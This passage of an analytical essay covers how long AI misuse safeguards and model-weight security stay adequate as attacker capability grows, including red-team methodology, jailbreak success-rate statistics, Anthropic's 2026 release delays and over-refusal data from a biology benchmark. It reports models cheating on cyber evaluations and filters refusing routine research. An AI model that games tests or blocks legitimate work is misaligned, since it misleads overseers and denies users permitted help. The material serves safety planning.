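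Both findings cover only people whom Anthropic caught using its models, and the company chose the campaigns because they were notable. None of the hackers in these campaigns used Anthropic's most capable models, so the campaigns may understate what attackers can do with those models. But stealing an AI company's weights would probably be harder than attacking many of the campaigns' victims was.

AI also helps more with some kinds of theft than others. RAND's list includes theft through staff, suppliers and physical access to buildings, and hacking benchmarks measure none of these. AI could bring a criminal group close to a state's hacking skill, but states may keep a large advantage in these other methods.

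### Do defenders gain more?

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers find them, and they often get the models first. In June 2026, notable organisations published about 1,500 serious flaws, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026). Project Glasswing has counted more than 10,000, many not yet public. The security company Palo Alto Networks said the latest models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

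Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, may be the best case for the defenders. Its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. Programs contain a limited number of flaws, so thorough checking may leave even a much better model with little to find. But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, and an AI company also depends on much software that has been checked far less.

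Counts of discovered flaws don't show whether attackers or defenders are winning, because a flaw remains useful to attackers until the software's maker has fixed it and every user has installed the fix. The defenders' head start is also short, because open-weight models trail closed ones by only about 4 to 7 months in hacking ability. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) interprets a warning from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a sign that their cybersecurity agencies no longer think they can keep these capabilities from malicious users.

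In its risk report, Anthropic also expects models to improve faster than companies' defences, so attackers will become too sophisticated for those defences to stop reliably. This admission carries some weight because the company has reason to present its security favourably.

However, model weights are much larger than most things companies protect, so they take longer to steal. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. If hardware limits the data leaving the protected system to one megabyte per second, copying the model takes about 32 days. A thief's skill with software does little to shorten that time, so the defenders have about a month to notice the theft.

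RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought they were very useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and badly disrupt legitimate use. A company serving millions of customers must send out a lot of data, and RAND concluded that running a public service at SL5 needs more research.

The evidence suggests that AI currently helps attackers more than defenders in ordinary company networks, which run varied software and are often patched late. It may help defenders more in a small, isolated system that runs little software and limits outgoing data. If so, weight security would depend more on whether the developer accepts the cost and inconvenience of such a system than on who has the better AI. No one has published a test of the latest models against such a system.

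### How long stolen weights stay valuable

A thief's advantage shrinks as other developers catch up, and ends once an equally capable open-weight model appears. A model that has been on sale for months is therefore worth less to a thief than one its developer has not yet released.

A stolen model loses value because more people can get the same capability, including people who could never have stolen it, but this does not make the model less dangerous. Weight security delays the spread of a capability, which gives the rest of society time to prepare. A theft shortens or eliminates that delay, depending on whether the thief keeps the copy private.

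An intruder who stays in a developer's systems can also take the next model. According to RAND, most of the advanced groups behind long-running attacks go undiscovered for years. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of never became public. The small number of known thefts is therefore weak evidence that current security works.

The weights of a model that can automate AI research might keep their value longer, because a thief with enough computing power could use the model to develop better ones instead of falling behind. Stolen research secrets could have a similar effect, since they help with later models as well as the current one.

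### How long stronger protection takes to build

A developer can retrain a filter in a day, but some SL5 measures take years. Thiergart and colleagues focus on those with the longest lead times, such as constructing secure buildings and getting chip makers to add security features to their designs. The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The six-month figure applies only to companies that have already made the slow preparations.

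Attackers' AI keeps improving during construction. The table shows how much the time horizon for hacking tasks would grow at three of the estimated doubling times if the trend continued.

| Doubling time | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 3 times | 8 times | 23 times |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus Research) | 4 times | 19 times | 80 times |
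| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 6 times | 34 times | 200 times |

Nobody knows how time horizon relates to the likelihood of theft, and a horizon 34 times as long does not make theft 34 times as likely. But a company that designs its security against today's attackers and takes three years to build it will face very different attackers when it finishes.

SL5 could also be needed before it is available. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated AI researchers by 2028, the early end of the Task Force's target. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to speed up the work. RAND's 2024 study, which Nevo led, concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

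Cost is a further obstacle. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that each additional layer of protection costs a company much more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to society. It proposes that governments share the costs or guarantee purchases from companies that meet the standard. Without such support, a developer that built SL5 alone would spend more money and do research more slowly, and its competitors could still leave similar weights less well protected.

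## How can a tipping point be estimated and turned into a date?

Some of the strongest protections for model weights take years to build, so a developer needs to know well in advance when its present safeguards will stop being adequate. An analyst can estimate a safeguard's tipping point by working back from the amount of harm people will tolerate, by testing an unchanged safeguard against successively newer AI models, or by asking experts in a structured way. Each method gives a capability level, and the analyst needs a forecast of how fast AI will improve to turn that level into a date.

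### Working back from tolerated harm

Clymer and colleagues, several of them from AISI, wrote an example safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is within a limit. It describes an invented developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The argument links a red team's effort to attackers' behaviour, and that behaviour to expected annual harm.

Specialists first write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps leading to the harm. Red-team members try to get the assistant to answer them, in any order, and the developer records how many requests each person has completed after a given time. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the unprotected model's answer. The developer then combines the results into one curve and extends it beyond the length of the test.

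A red team that doesn't try hard makes a weak safeguard look strong. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest hiring contractors with a record of breaking safeguards, paying them a bonus when they succeed, and making sure they own no shares in the developer. A public bounty programme, which pays participants only for success, adds a wider range of ideas.

The main test doesn't ban accounts, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time on the filters. A second team separately measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and the developer adds that time whenever a member of the first team would have been banned.

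The developer calculates the expected harm per year from the curve and from experts' estimates of how many attackers there are, how long they would keep trying and how likely they are to succeed. It then compares that harm with the limit.

To find a tipping point, an analyst would repeat the calculation for more and more capable models until the harm reaches the limit. Clymer and colleagues don't take this step. The developer they describe keeps testing after release, forecasts the risk one month ahead, and promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the risk is about to exceed the limit. They call the one-month period arbitrary, and it would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause serious harm within days.

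They also acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, including that the number of attempts per year stays the same. This assumption matters more for a tipping point than for a single model, because more capable models may attract more attackers. A developer can compensate by choosing cautious values, but too much caution causes false alarms that burden the company for no benefit.

### Testing an unchanged safeguard

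A developer can also measure directly how a safeguard weakens as attackers' AI improves. It saves one version of a filter and fixes the tasks, the computing budget and the highest tolerable attack success rate. Successive generations of AI models then try to defeat that version until one exceeds the rate.

Panfilov and colleagues did much of this for refusals by fitting a capability-gap curve. The ReproBAIT experiment applied a similar idea to access controls, but its four coding agents were all recent.

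The test needs far fewer trials when it compares AI generations that are further apart in capability. Suppose attackers defeat a filter 5% of the time, and the rate grows by a factor of √2 (about 1.4) each time their AI doubles in capability. After one doubling the rate is 7%, and the developer would need about 2,000 trials with each generation to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. After four doublings the rate is 20%, and about 70 trials with each generation are enough. The developer can use older models as the weaker attackers, so it doesn't have to wait for those four doublings.

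This method shows how long a safeguard lasts if nobody repairs it. For a filter that the developer retrains every day, the result is more useful as a measure of how much repair it needs. Newer attacker models may also have learned about published jailbreaks from their training data. Real attackers have the same advantage, but this prior knowledge makes it harder to tell how much of the safeguard's decline comes from better AI. The analyst still has to get the tolerable attack success rate elsewhere.

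### Asking experts

SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses experts to estimate numbers that no laboratory test can provide, such as how many people will attempt an attack next year. It divides a risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack causes. The experts estimate these first for attackers who make little or no use of AI, and then for attackers with AI at several levels of benchmark performance.

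The procedure is called IDEA, for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. It is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, discuss their reasons, and then revise their answers. For each quantity, they give the lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess, because people tend to be overconfident when asked for a single number.

The analyst turns these answers into probability distributions and draws many random combinations from them, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation gives a range of yearly harm for each capability level. The tipping point is the level at which the harm crosses the limit, and the range shows how confident the analyst can be in that estimate.

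Collecting estimates from experts is a lot of work. One of SaferAI's ransomware models has ten factors and five capability levels, so each expert has to supply 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, two rounds take weeks or months. But once the experts have linked benchmark scores to risk, an analyst can use a new model's score to estimate its risk without asking them again.

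Expert estimates are hard to check because there is little data on harm people have caused with AI. For biological weapons, the lack of recent attacks at least puts an upper bound on the risk. Experts may also share a mistaken assumption, which averaging their answers won't correct.

The three methods work best together. Red-team tests can supply the current defeat rate, tests of an unchanged safeguard can show how fast that rate grows, and experts can estimate the number of attempts and how much the model helps.

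### A worked example

All the numbers about the safeguard in this example are invented. Each year, 20 people or groups make a serious attempt at some kind of attack, and in 5% of these attempts they defeat the safeguard. Defeating it raises an attempt's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. The expected number of extra successes per year is

20 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.001

or one in a thousand years. The limit is 0.01 per year, or one in a century, so the risk can grow tenfold before the safeguard becomes inadequate.

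The example measures capability by time horizon, here the length of tasks that a model completes half the time. Suppose the help a model gives (the 0.1 points) doubles whenever the time horizon doubles. A tenfold increase in help then takes log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings, which puts the tipping point at ten times today's time horizon.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) for the evaluation group METR, reports that time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, 3.3 doublings take about 12 months.

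So far the example has assumed that attackers get no better at defeating the safeguard. If the defeat rate also grows by √2 per doubling, the number of extra successes grows by 2 × √2 = 2.8 per doubling. Only 2.2 doublings then remain, or 8 months. In general,

doublings left = log₂(limit / today's figure) / (1 + k)

where k is 0 if the defeat rate stays the same and 0.5 if it grows by √2 per doubling.

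If the developer stopped releasing more capable models, the help an attacker gets from defeating the safeguard would stay at 0.1 points, and only the defeat rate would grow. That rate would have to rise from 5% to 50% to reach the limit, which takes 6.6 doublings, or 24 months. Holding back new models would make this safeguard last three times as long, but attackers' AI would still eventually defeat it too often.

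The defeat rate is itself uncertain. If attackers defeat the safeguard twice in 40 test attempts, the developer knows only that the rate lies between roughly 1.6% and 16%. Assuming the rate doesn't grow, the 12-month estimate then becomes a range of 6 to 18 months. With 10 defeats in 200 attempts, the range narrows to about 9 to 15 months, and with 50 in 1,000, to about 11 to 13.

The table adds two slower paces, AISI's estimates for hacking tasks from February 2026 (4.7 months) and November 2025 (8 months).

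| Defeat rate | Doublings left | Months left if each takes 3.6 months | If each takes 4.7 months | If each takes 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1.6% | 5.0 | 18 | 23 | 40 |
| Stays at 5% | 3.3 | 12 | 16 | 27 |
| Starts at 5% and grows | 2.2 | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Stays at 16% | 1.6 | 6 | 8 | 13 |

### Uncertainty about the level

The tipping point itself varies from row to row because of uncertainty about the safeguard. Within a row, only the date changes, because the pace of AI progress is uncertain.

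This is why the analyst should state the level first. In November 2025, an analyst using AISI's estimate would have given the safeguard 27 months. Three months later, AISI's new estimate would have put the same 3.3 doublings at 16 months. The analyst would have had to change the date, but not retest the safeguard or ask the experts for new estimates. If the analyst had published only "27 months", readers couldn't have made the correction themselves.

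An error in the estimated level shifts the date by a predictable amount. If the number of attempts, the defeat rate or the help from the model is actually twice the estimate, the tipping point comes one doubling earlier, which is 3.6 months at METR's pace. An analyst who doubles all three estimates to be safe therefore moves the tipping point three doublings earlier, leaving about one month instead of 12.

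The range of 6 to 18 months accounts only for uncertainty about the defeat rate. If the number of attempts and the help from the model are just as uncertain, and the three errors are independent, the range widens to about 2 to 22 months. Red-team testing can reduce only the uncertainty about the defeat rate, because the other two estimates depend on expert judgement and uplift studies.

Counting in doublings assumes that each doubling adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take a person from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

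Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly evenly with each doubling, which supports using doublings for today's models. But a developer who measured how fast a safeguard weakened while attackers' time horizons grew from 3 to 30 minutes could underestimate how much each later doubling will weaken it.

### Uncertainty about the pace

METR's doubling time appears robust to errors in the data behind it. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including tasks that some people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would shift the 12 months in the example by about one month at most.

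The time horizons were less certain. A consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or 1.2 doublings. If the error affects every model equally, it doesn't change the estimate, because the tipping point in the example is ten times today's horizon. It matters if the analyst states the tipping point in hours and then relies on another organisation's measurements to see whether a model has reached it. METR may also have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

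The present pace is much less certain to continue. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic that found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

If 3.6 months per doubling corresponds to the middle of that interval, the ends correspond to 5.5 and 2.4 months, and the safeguard in the example would last 18 or 8 months instead of 12. This conversion is rough because the assessment used a different measure of capability. Still, it suggests that the pace adds almost as much uncertainty as a defeat rate known only to be between 1.6% and 16%.

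A pace measured on software may also be wrong for other kinds of misuse. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers and developers can train models on the results. Progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to check. METR's figure is therefore a more natural choice for hacking than for laboratory biology. If a model's help with biology doubled at half that pace, every 7.2 months, the 12 months would become 24.

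### Tests that understate capability

Testers usually limit how much computing a model can use on each task, and this limit can greatly affect the results. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models succeeded 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours.

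The difference is 2.8 doublings. If the developer in the example measured the model's help with the smaller budget but attackers use the larger one, the safeguard could stop being adequate in about two months instead of 12.

The measured pace depends on the budget too. AISI based its doubling time of 4.7 months on the smaller budget. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. That difference would shorten the doubling time from 4.7 months to roughly 2.9, and the safeguard's remaining life from 16 months to 10. This is only an approximation, because the 4.7 months and the 60% cover different periods.

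Small token budgets cut off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a person needs. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long one takes millions, and a week-long one takes billions. AISI's simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

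The UK AI Security Institute explained in March 2026 that, until recently, extra computing had rarely changed test results because many models lost track of long tasks or could not recover from mistakes. Newer models benefit more from extra computing, so a test with a fixed computing budget can understate capability by more each year.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and recommends reporting results for a range of compute budgets. Results at large budgets show what well-funded attackers could do, and results at small budgets are more relevant to attackers with little money. An analyst can therefore calculate a separate tipping point for each class of attacker, using the budget that class could afford. These tipping points will shift as computing gets cheaper, even if the models stay the same.

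More computing doesn't always help. On a benchmark of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. The correction for hacking could therefore be far too large for tasks without such feedback.

### Running out of hard tasks

A benchmark can show that a model is below a tipping point only if it includes tasks the model fails. METR has had to add harder tasks, on which public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours. If 27 hours is today's level, the tipping point in the example is 270 hours, and testing for it would require tasks that take a skilled person almost seven working weeks.

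Such tasks are expensive because testers have to pay people to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million. At the same hourly cost, 50 tasks of 270 hours would cost more than $8 million. By the time people had finished them, the length of tasks AI can complete might have doubled at least once more.

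Without harder tasks, an analyst can tell that a model has passed the top of the scale but not by how much. The same problem affects expert estimates, which link risk to benchmark scores. Once models complete every task, their scores can't rise any further, even if the risk does.

### Tests that overstate capability

Models can also score well without having the skill a test should measure. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer through a flaw in the test may be unable to carry out the attack on a real network. Testers who count such successes will judge the model to be closer to the tipping point than it is, so they need to review what the model did as well as its score.

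Good benchmark results may also fail to carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own research. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

A constant gap would not change the 3.3 doublings, as long as the developer measured the model's help in realistic conditions. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. If misuse is more like this messy research work than a benchmark, the safeguard in the example could last longer than 12 months. However, the companies' data don't cover misuse, and an attacker can often choose the targets where AI works best.

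### When testers find no break

If testers try 1,000 jailbreaks and none works, the true success rate could still be above zero. If each try succeeds with probability q and the tries are independent, the chance of 1,000 failures is (1 − q)^1000. This is 5% when q is about 0.3%, so the testers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. In general, the 95% upper limit after n failures and no successes is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

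Timm and colleagues used this rule to calculate a minimum cost of about $14,000 for a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They assembled their 1,000 random attacks from building blocks that can form more than 100 million different attacks. If the 1,000 were a representative sample, a success rate of 0.3% would mean 300,000 working jailbreaks.

The limit is higher if some of the attacks are near copies of each other. If the 1,000 attacks are ten versions each of 100 ideas, the testers have closer to 100 independent trials, and the limit rises from 0.3% to about 3%. The limit is also higher if the scoring misses successful attacks. If it misses 24% of them, as Timm and colleagues' automatic scoring did, the limit rises from 0.3% to about 0.4%.

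Even a correct limit applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried. If 30,000 fixed attacks all failed, the limit would fall to 0.01%, but adaptive attacks would still be untested.

The limit also applies to a single try, whereas the 5% in the worked example covers an attacker's whole attempt, which may last months. At 0.3% per independent try, an attacker reaches 5% after only 17 tries.

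Testers can learn more from failed attempts to get a harmful answer by measuring how close each one came to succeeding. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce a harmful answer, even when that probability was very small. The highest probability they found rose predictably with the number of queries, so they could forecast harmful answers for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

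A developer could use such a forecast to estimate, from a million test queries, what might happen in a billion real ones. But the forecast is unlikely to predict the success of a new type of attack, because the test queries would contain nothing like it.

For the worked example, the most direct evidence would be complete simulated attempts, in which a red team works as long as a real attacker would. By the rule of three, 60 such attempts without a defeat would support a defeat rate below 5%. If each attempt took two weeks, the shortest effort that Clymer and colleagues count as an attempt, the test would take 120 weeks of work. Sixty testers could finish it in two weeks, but one tester would need more than two years, which is longer than the example's 12 months.

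## What can take over when a safeguard is no longer enough?

When a safeguard is close to becoming inadequate, the developer can strengthen it, add another, give fewer users access or withhold the model. Governments and other companies can add protections outside the model, such as checks on DNA orders. All of these take time to put in place, and the quickest ones tend to be crude or short-lived. A developer may therefore need a quick measure to use while it prepares a lasting one.

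### Starting before the tipping point

If work on a replacement takes T months and AI capability doubles every d months, the developer has to start T/d doublings before the tipping point. At METR's pace of 3.6 months per doubling, a developer who needs nine months has to start 2.5 doublings early, when the time horizon is only 2^(−2.5), or 18%, of what it will be at the tipping point.

| Time needed for the replacement | Time horizon when work must start, as a share of the tipping point (3.6 months per doubling) | The same, at 8 months per doubling |
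|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 82% | 92% |
| 3 months | 56% | 77% |
| 9 months | 18% | 46% |
| 3 years | 0.1% | 4% |

The safeguard in the earlier worked example had 12 months left. If a replacement takes nine months to develop, the developer would have to start within three months. If it takes three years, the developer would have needed to start two years ago.

Progress may also speed up during the work. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 2.4 just after the developer began the nine-month job, the 2.5 doublings would take only six months, and the old safeguard would be inadequate for the last three months.

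### Anthropic from April to November 2026

Anthropic replaced or supplemented its safeguards several times in 2026, which makes it the best-documented case to compare with this idea. In April it decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public. It gave the model's large increase in capabilities as the reason, citing its lead over Claude Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. The programmer Simon Willison also quotes the company as saying that it first had to develop safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, especially for hacking. Anthropic cited evidence of what the model could do, not of how easily anyone had defeated a filter.

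Anthropic restricted access to the model in place of the missing filters. Its *Project Glasswing* lists 12 launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Anthropic itself, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They used the model to look for flaws in their own systems. A developer can restrict access quickly because it doesn't have to invent anything. Anthropic also planned to try its new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model.

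Less than three months later, the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that new classifiers flagged dangerous requests and passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Behold Mythos!* adds that users saw a message when this happened. A user whose request triggers the classifiers gets only the weaker model's help, so this arrangement works until the weaker model is itself too dangerous.

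Three months is about 0.8 doublings at METR's pace, but it isn't a fair measure of how long such filters take to build, because Anthropic already had biology filters and made the new ones deliberately crude. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, and that it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, a very broad biology filter let the company release the model instead of holding it back while it worked on a more precise filter. A developer can therefore shorten the lead time by accepting more false alarms, which means blocking more of its users' harmless requests.

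In June, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days after an alleged hacking jailbreak, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, and later restored them. The company had judged its filters adequate and the government initially disagreed, but there was no published limit that could have settled the disagreement.

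In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described two further delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). This pause is the closest match to a tipping point as defined here, because the required strength had risen above what the filters could provide, even though the filters had not become worse. Amodei's statement includes no figure for the required strength or for what the filters could provide.

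Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This time, the safeguards it considered inadequate were the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. This delay is separate from the release pause, which lasts until the filters improve, although CyberScoop treats the two as one. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that no incident prompted the training delay and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard.

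During the delay, staff work on the protections that are supposed to replace it. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Six weeks is enough time to remove unnecessary access to weights or install new monitoring, but far too little to construct the secure buildings that the strongest level of weight security requires.

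The training delay fits the idea of lead time well, because Anthropic set the higher standard before the weights it wants to protect existed. The other decisions fit less well. In April, and again before the release pause, Anthropic had models that were too capable for its filters, so it had started work on the filters too late or made too little progress. This happened in April partly because Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws. A developer planning by the trend would have expected about seven more months to build filters.

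Outsiders have no easy way to confirm any of this. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished training one set of models and would have spent the six weeks refining them anyway. Evaluators inside the company could find out, and CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture access similar to that of its employees.

### How much time a delay buys

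Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. It suggests that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The delays proposed so far would add much less time.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can start the postponed training run with better methods.

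Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to develop its successors. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. Lifland estimated the effect of both, assuming that companies kept them in place throughout the period of rapid progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

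| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days |

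Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is limited because researchers keep using the best model already deployed, which is only slightly behind the new one. All these figures depend on a model of how AI speeds up its own development, and Lifland calls the estimates for the longer waiting period highly uncertain.

The training delay gives Anthropic the full six weeks to improve the security of its next model's weights, because that model will exist six weeks later than planned. The estimate of 2 to 3 days matters instead for defences that society needs before anyone has dangerous capabilities. If such a defence takes nine months to build, 2 to 3 days contribute almost nothing, and even 126 days would be less than half of the time needed.

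Delay also stops helping at some point, which depends on other developers. In the worked example, holding back new models tripled the safeguard's remaining life, but only because nobody else offered the same help. Amodei notes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Once a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a developer that is still waiting prevents little misuse. While the developer waits, attackers' AI also improves. At METR's pace, its time horizon grows by about 30% in six weeks.

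A law that applied to every company would remove part of this problem. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei favours blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. The choice depends partly on whether anyone can locate a tipping point. Amodei's rule requires an official to decide whether a safeguard is strong enough for a given model, and Lifland expects disputes over such decisions because risk assessment is immature. A cap avoids that judgement but also slows harmless research.

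### Adding a layer or narrowing access

A developer can keep the existing safeguard and put another behind it. In the worked example, the safeguard lasted 8 months when attackers kept getting better at defeating it. Suppose the developer adds an independent layer that stops nine out of ten attackers who get past the first. The risk falls tenfold, so it can now grow a hundredfold before it reaches the limit. But attackers also get better at defeating the second layer. If it weakens as fast as the first, the number of doublings left is

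log₂(100) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 3.3

or 12 months. A layer that stops 90% of the remaining attackers therefore buys only four more months. If a single jailbreak often works on both layers, so that half of those who defeat the first also get past the second, it buys a little over two months.

Additional layers work best when they fail for different reasons. A second filter trained on the same examples as the first will probably miss many of the same requests, but an investigator who reviews an account's activity over several weeks may notice a pattern that no single request reveals. Anthropic retains customers' data for 30 days, which makes such reviews possible. According to *Behold Mythos!*, this retention began with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

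Narrower access can also take over from a filter, as it did in April, but there is constant pressure to widen it. Anthropic later extended Project Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. Each one adds some chance that an employee misuses the model or an intruder breaks into an account. If that chance were 0.1% per organisation per year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one such case in a year would be about 5% with 50 organisations and 18% with 200. The programme therefore gets riskier as it grows, even if new members are as trustworthy as the first ones. Excluding organisations also has a drawback, because they can't use the best available model to check their software.

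### What legitimate users lose

Under the Dutch definition, a strategy also reaches a tipping point when society will no longer accept it. A filter that blocks too much ordinary work could reach this point while it can still stop attackers.

Biologists have the most reason to complain about refusals. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes a test with 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that look routine but conceal a hazard. Fourteen specialists wrote them. Across 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

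Combinations that refused more hazards also refused more routine tasks, with a correlation of 0.91. LatchBio concludes that the safeguards mostly react to wording, since the routine tasks were full of words such as "pathogen" and the hazardous ones were written without them. Most of the refusals came from the developers' filters. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks before they reached GPT-5.5, and the model refused 4%.

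LatchBio makes software for biologists and would benefit from fewer refusals, and its specialists wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning words. Both facts may make the safeguards look worse than they are in general use. But a determined attacker would avoid those words too, so the comparison fairly tests how well the filters handle people who try to hide their purpose.

If filters react mainly to wording, making them stricter blocks more legitimate research along with more misuse. Suppose that one in 10,000 biology requests is dangerous. For every 10,000 requests, a filter that blocks 40% of the harmless ones turns away about 4,000 legitimate requests and at most one dangerous one. This may still be worthwhile if the dangerous request could contribute to a pandemic, but it is a poor tradeoff if the attacker can rephrase the request or ask an open-weight model.

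Safeguards restrict the average user far less than they restrict a biologist. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic reports that Fable scored 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks and Mythos scored 75.3%, and the difference comes from tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. Most scientific work is far from any dangerous subject, so the safeguards hinder only a small group whose work is close to one. That group includes people who develop vaccines and track outbreaks, whose research also helps defend against biological attacks.

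Developers can reduce these drawbacks by sending flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, or by giving vetted researchers a less restricted version. LatchBio's results suggest that letting a model reason about a request may also help. When the testers asked models to judge whether a task was acceptable, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when the testers asked the models to do the tasks. The gain is small, and LatchBio calls the estimates preliminary because the filters blocked so many requests before the models could consider them.

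There is also a limit to how far a developer can widen the safety margin. A filter that blocks almost every question about viruses effectively withdraws the subject from the public, and protection then depends on vetting the people who still have access.

### Checking orders for DNA

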